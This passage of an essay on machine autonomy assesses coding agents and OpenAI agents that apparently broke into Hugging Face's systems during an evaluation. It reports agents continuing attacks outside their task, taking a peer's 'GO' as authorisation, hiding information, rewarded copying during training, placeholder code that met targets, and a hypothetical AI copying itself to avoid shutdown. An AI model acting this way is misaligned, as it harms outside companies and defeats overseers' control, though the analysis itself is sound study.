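The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the others whether to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped the idea.

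If we count the model's reasoning as one mechanism shared by all these agents, it probably meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard. It recognised moral reasons in a range of situations, and at least once it acted differently because of one. But the agents look very much like the robot that recognises every drought and stops watering only when its shed catches fire. One agent could tell that it needed permission but not who was entitled to give it. OpenAI describes how it hesitated to run unauthorised code, then saw another agent post "GO" with a six-minute deadline and took this as authorisation.

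As for ends, OpenAI's technical report calls the attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. A reader's comment on Cotra's Planned Obsolescence post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, similarly suggests that communicating and hiding information may simply have been useful for completing the task. This explanation fits most of what happened, but some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts so that others could learn from the results.

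This is the best evidence in the case for an end that nobody assigned, but it has other possible explanations. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate when it gives them a tool for it, and thinks the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool. Many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, and one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Other agents also pressured them, and an agent that adopts a goal under pressure from another is in much the same position as the clerk who posted her manager's letter.

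Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack, so the agents pass if the only test is whether someone planned the particular action. But training had rewarded similar conduct. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a reward. The agents' inclination to cheat therefore came partly from a procedure that OpenAI designed, though OpenAI didn't want the result. Nobody knows whether the model could have shed this inclination by its own efforts.

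The message board slightly resembles Luhmann's picture of a group as communications that produce more communications. Messages led to replies, and the agents developed conventions for personal mailboxes and signatures. But the group couldn't start new agents; only OpenAI did that. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, probably because of an outside process, and activity on the board declined.

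People's reactions varied. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, dwells on the agents' self-sacrifice and says they unanimously decided against informing a human. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered telling anyone, so the group hardly made a decision at all. OpenAI took what Strawson called the objective attitude and responded with retraining, monitoring and stronger security.

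### The verdicts

In the table, "disputed" means the verdict depends on which account one accepts or how one interprets the behaviour, and "unknown" means nobody has made the observations that would settle it.

| Test | Thermostat | Bun agents | Hugging Face agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Passed: it keeps the room warm | Passed: their version of Bun passed all the existing tests | Passed: they broke into a real company's systems |
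| Goal-directedness | Passed: it can't do less than its best | Unknown: nobody measured their best, though the placeholders suggest a shortfall | Unknown: they were very persistent, but nobody measured their best |
| Independence | Passed at the lowest level: it runs unattended but learns nothing | Passed for writing code, failed for planning the project | Passed: they chose methods and partners without permission |
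| Reasons | Failed: it detects a temperature and nothing else | Unknown: they may have accepted bad objections as readily as good ones | Disputed: they recognised reasons to stop but seldom acted on them |
| Ends | Failed: a person chose the temperature | Failed: each agent's aim came with its role | Disputed: most served the goal of passing, but some gave up their own chance to help others |
| Origin | Failed: its maker planned what it does, and it can revise nothing | Unknown: nobody has tested whether the model could shed what its training instilled | Disputed: nobody planned the attack, but training had rewarded similar conduct |
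| Living body | Failed: it doesn't maintain itself | Failed: they didn't need Bun's new version to keep running | Failed: only OpenAI could start new agents |
| Recognition by others | Failed: it can't assess a complaint | Disputed: they answered objections, but Sumner managed them by changing their workflows | Disputed: some people saw loyalty, while OpenAI saw a system to retrain |

### Where the two groups of agents part

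Both groups of agents at some point tried to meet a target in a way nobody wanted. The placeholders let Bun compile but didn't make it work, and the attacking agents produced correct flags that didn't show they had used the flaws. The Bun agents, however, kept to the wording of a loosely phrased request, on a project Sumner had given them. The instructions for ExploitGym expressly ruled out other methods and did not cover an outside company's computers.

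The two groups also had very different supervision. Sumner was reading the agents' output, so he noticed the placeholders and stopped them. At OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to agents that were already using an improvised message board during an earlier run of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also had systems to monitor its models' reasoning but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

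So the Bun agents used their abilities on an assigned task, under an engineer who corrected them. The other agents chose methods that nobody had authorised, possibly while still pursuing their assigned goal, and nobody corrected them for several days.

### Whether acting against instructions is self-government

The agents may have broken their instructions because they judged them and rejected them for something they cared about more, which would be some evidence of self-government. Or they may have pursued a passing score by any means available, because too little prevented them.

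One way to compare these explanations is to strengthen the outside control without changing the model. OpenAI did something close to this when it repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. With these in place, the model's tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. This favours the second explanation, because changing the instructions around a model should not so easily remove a settled aim of its own.

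The result isn't conclusive. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the instructions and the software together. People who govern themselves also respond to clearer instructions. A gardener who borrows her firm's van at weekends might stop when someone tells her that it isn't insured for private use, and she would still be governing herself. It matters whether the model took the new instructions as a reason or whether they merely triggered different behaviour. A researcher could test this by giving the model only the explanation, without the order, for example that Hugging Face is a real company and that its users would be harmed. If the model then left the company alone, but attacked a practice copy of its systems when told that this was allowed, it would seem to be acting on the explanation.

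Breaking a rule about how to reach a goal is also different from rejecting the goal. A student who copies in an exam breaks the rules to get the mark her school taught her to want. Most of the attacking agents were like her. They would have given better evidence of self-government by concluding that the test was pointless and stopping.

The few agents that refused to attack may have a better claim to autonomy than the 700 that took part, even though their refusal went against nobody's instructions. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and gave up a possible way of passing. That looks like weighing one concern against another. But their training to refuse harmful requests might explain it, and agents running on the same model in similar positions joined in. Chance could explain why some refused and others didn't, since small random differences in what a model writes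 can change its later reasoning. Testing this would require restarting a refusing agent many times from just before its decision. If it refused 19 times out of 20, the refusal would reflect something stable in how it reasons, but if it refused about half the time, it would be closer to the share-buying program that draws a random number.

### Three errors of judgement

Skill is not enough to show autonomy. The Bun agents did what Sumner considers a year's work for three engineers, but they would presumably have worked just as hard to translate the program back into Zig if he had asked. A trainee who botches her first file and then resigns because she thinks the whole project is a mistake is far less skilled, but she directs her own conduct, and nothing in Sumner's account shows the agents doing that.

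Unpredictability is no better as a sign of autonomy, since even a thermostat is hard to predict when it has a loose wire. How predictable a machine is also depends on what the observer knows. Sumner didn't expect the translation to succeed, and the people who restarted OpenAI's tests in July didn't foresee what the agents would do. But OpenAI later found in its training records that agents had been leaving one another notes since May and trying increasingly often to get around the limits of their tasks. Someone who had known this on 7 July would have been less surprised by the attack, but the agents would have been no less autonomous.

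The third error is to infer autonomy from disobedience. A stuck thermostat will heat the room to 30 degrees whatever its owner chooses, but nobody would call it autonomous. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves, as these agents did, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. This distinction is more useful than counting broken instructions, but it concerns control, and even a rogue AI might be serving somebody else's goal. For example, an agent told to pass a test might copy itself to another company's computers only so that nobody could switch it off before it passed.

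We can misread obedience in the same way. The clerk who posted the rejection letter may have seriously considered refusing. Her manager sees only that the letter went out, so couldn't tell her apart from a machine that couldn't refuse.
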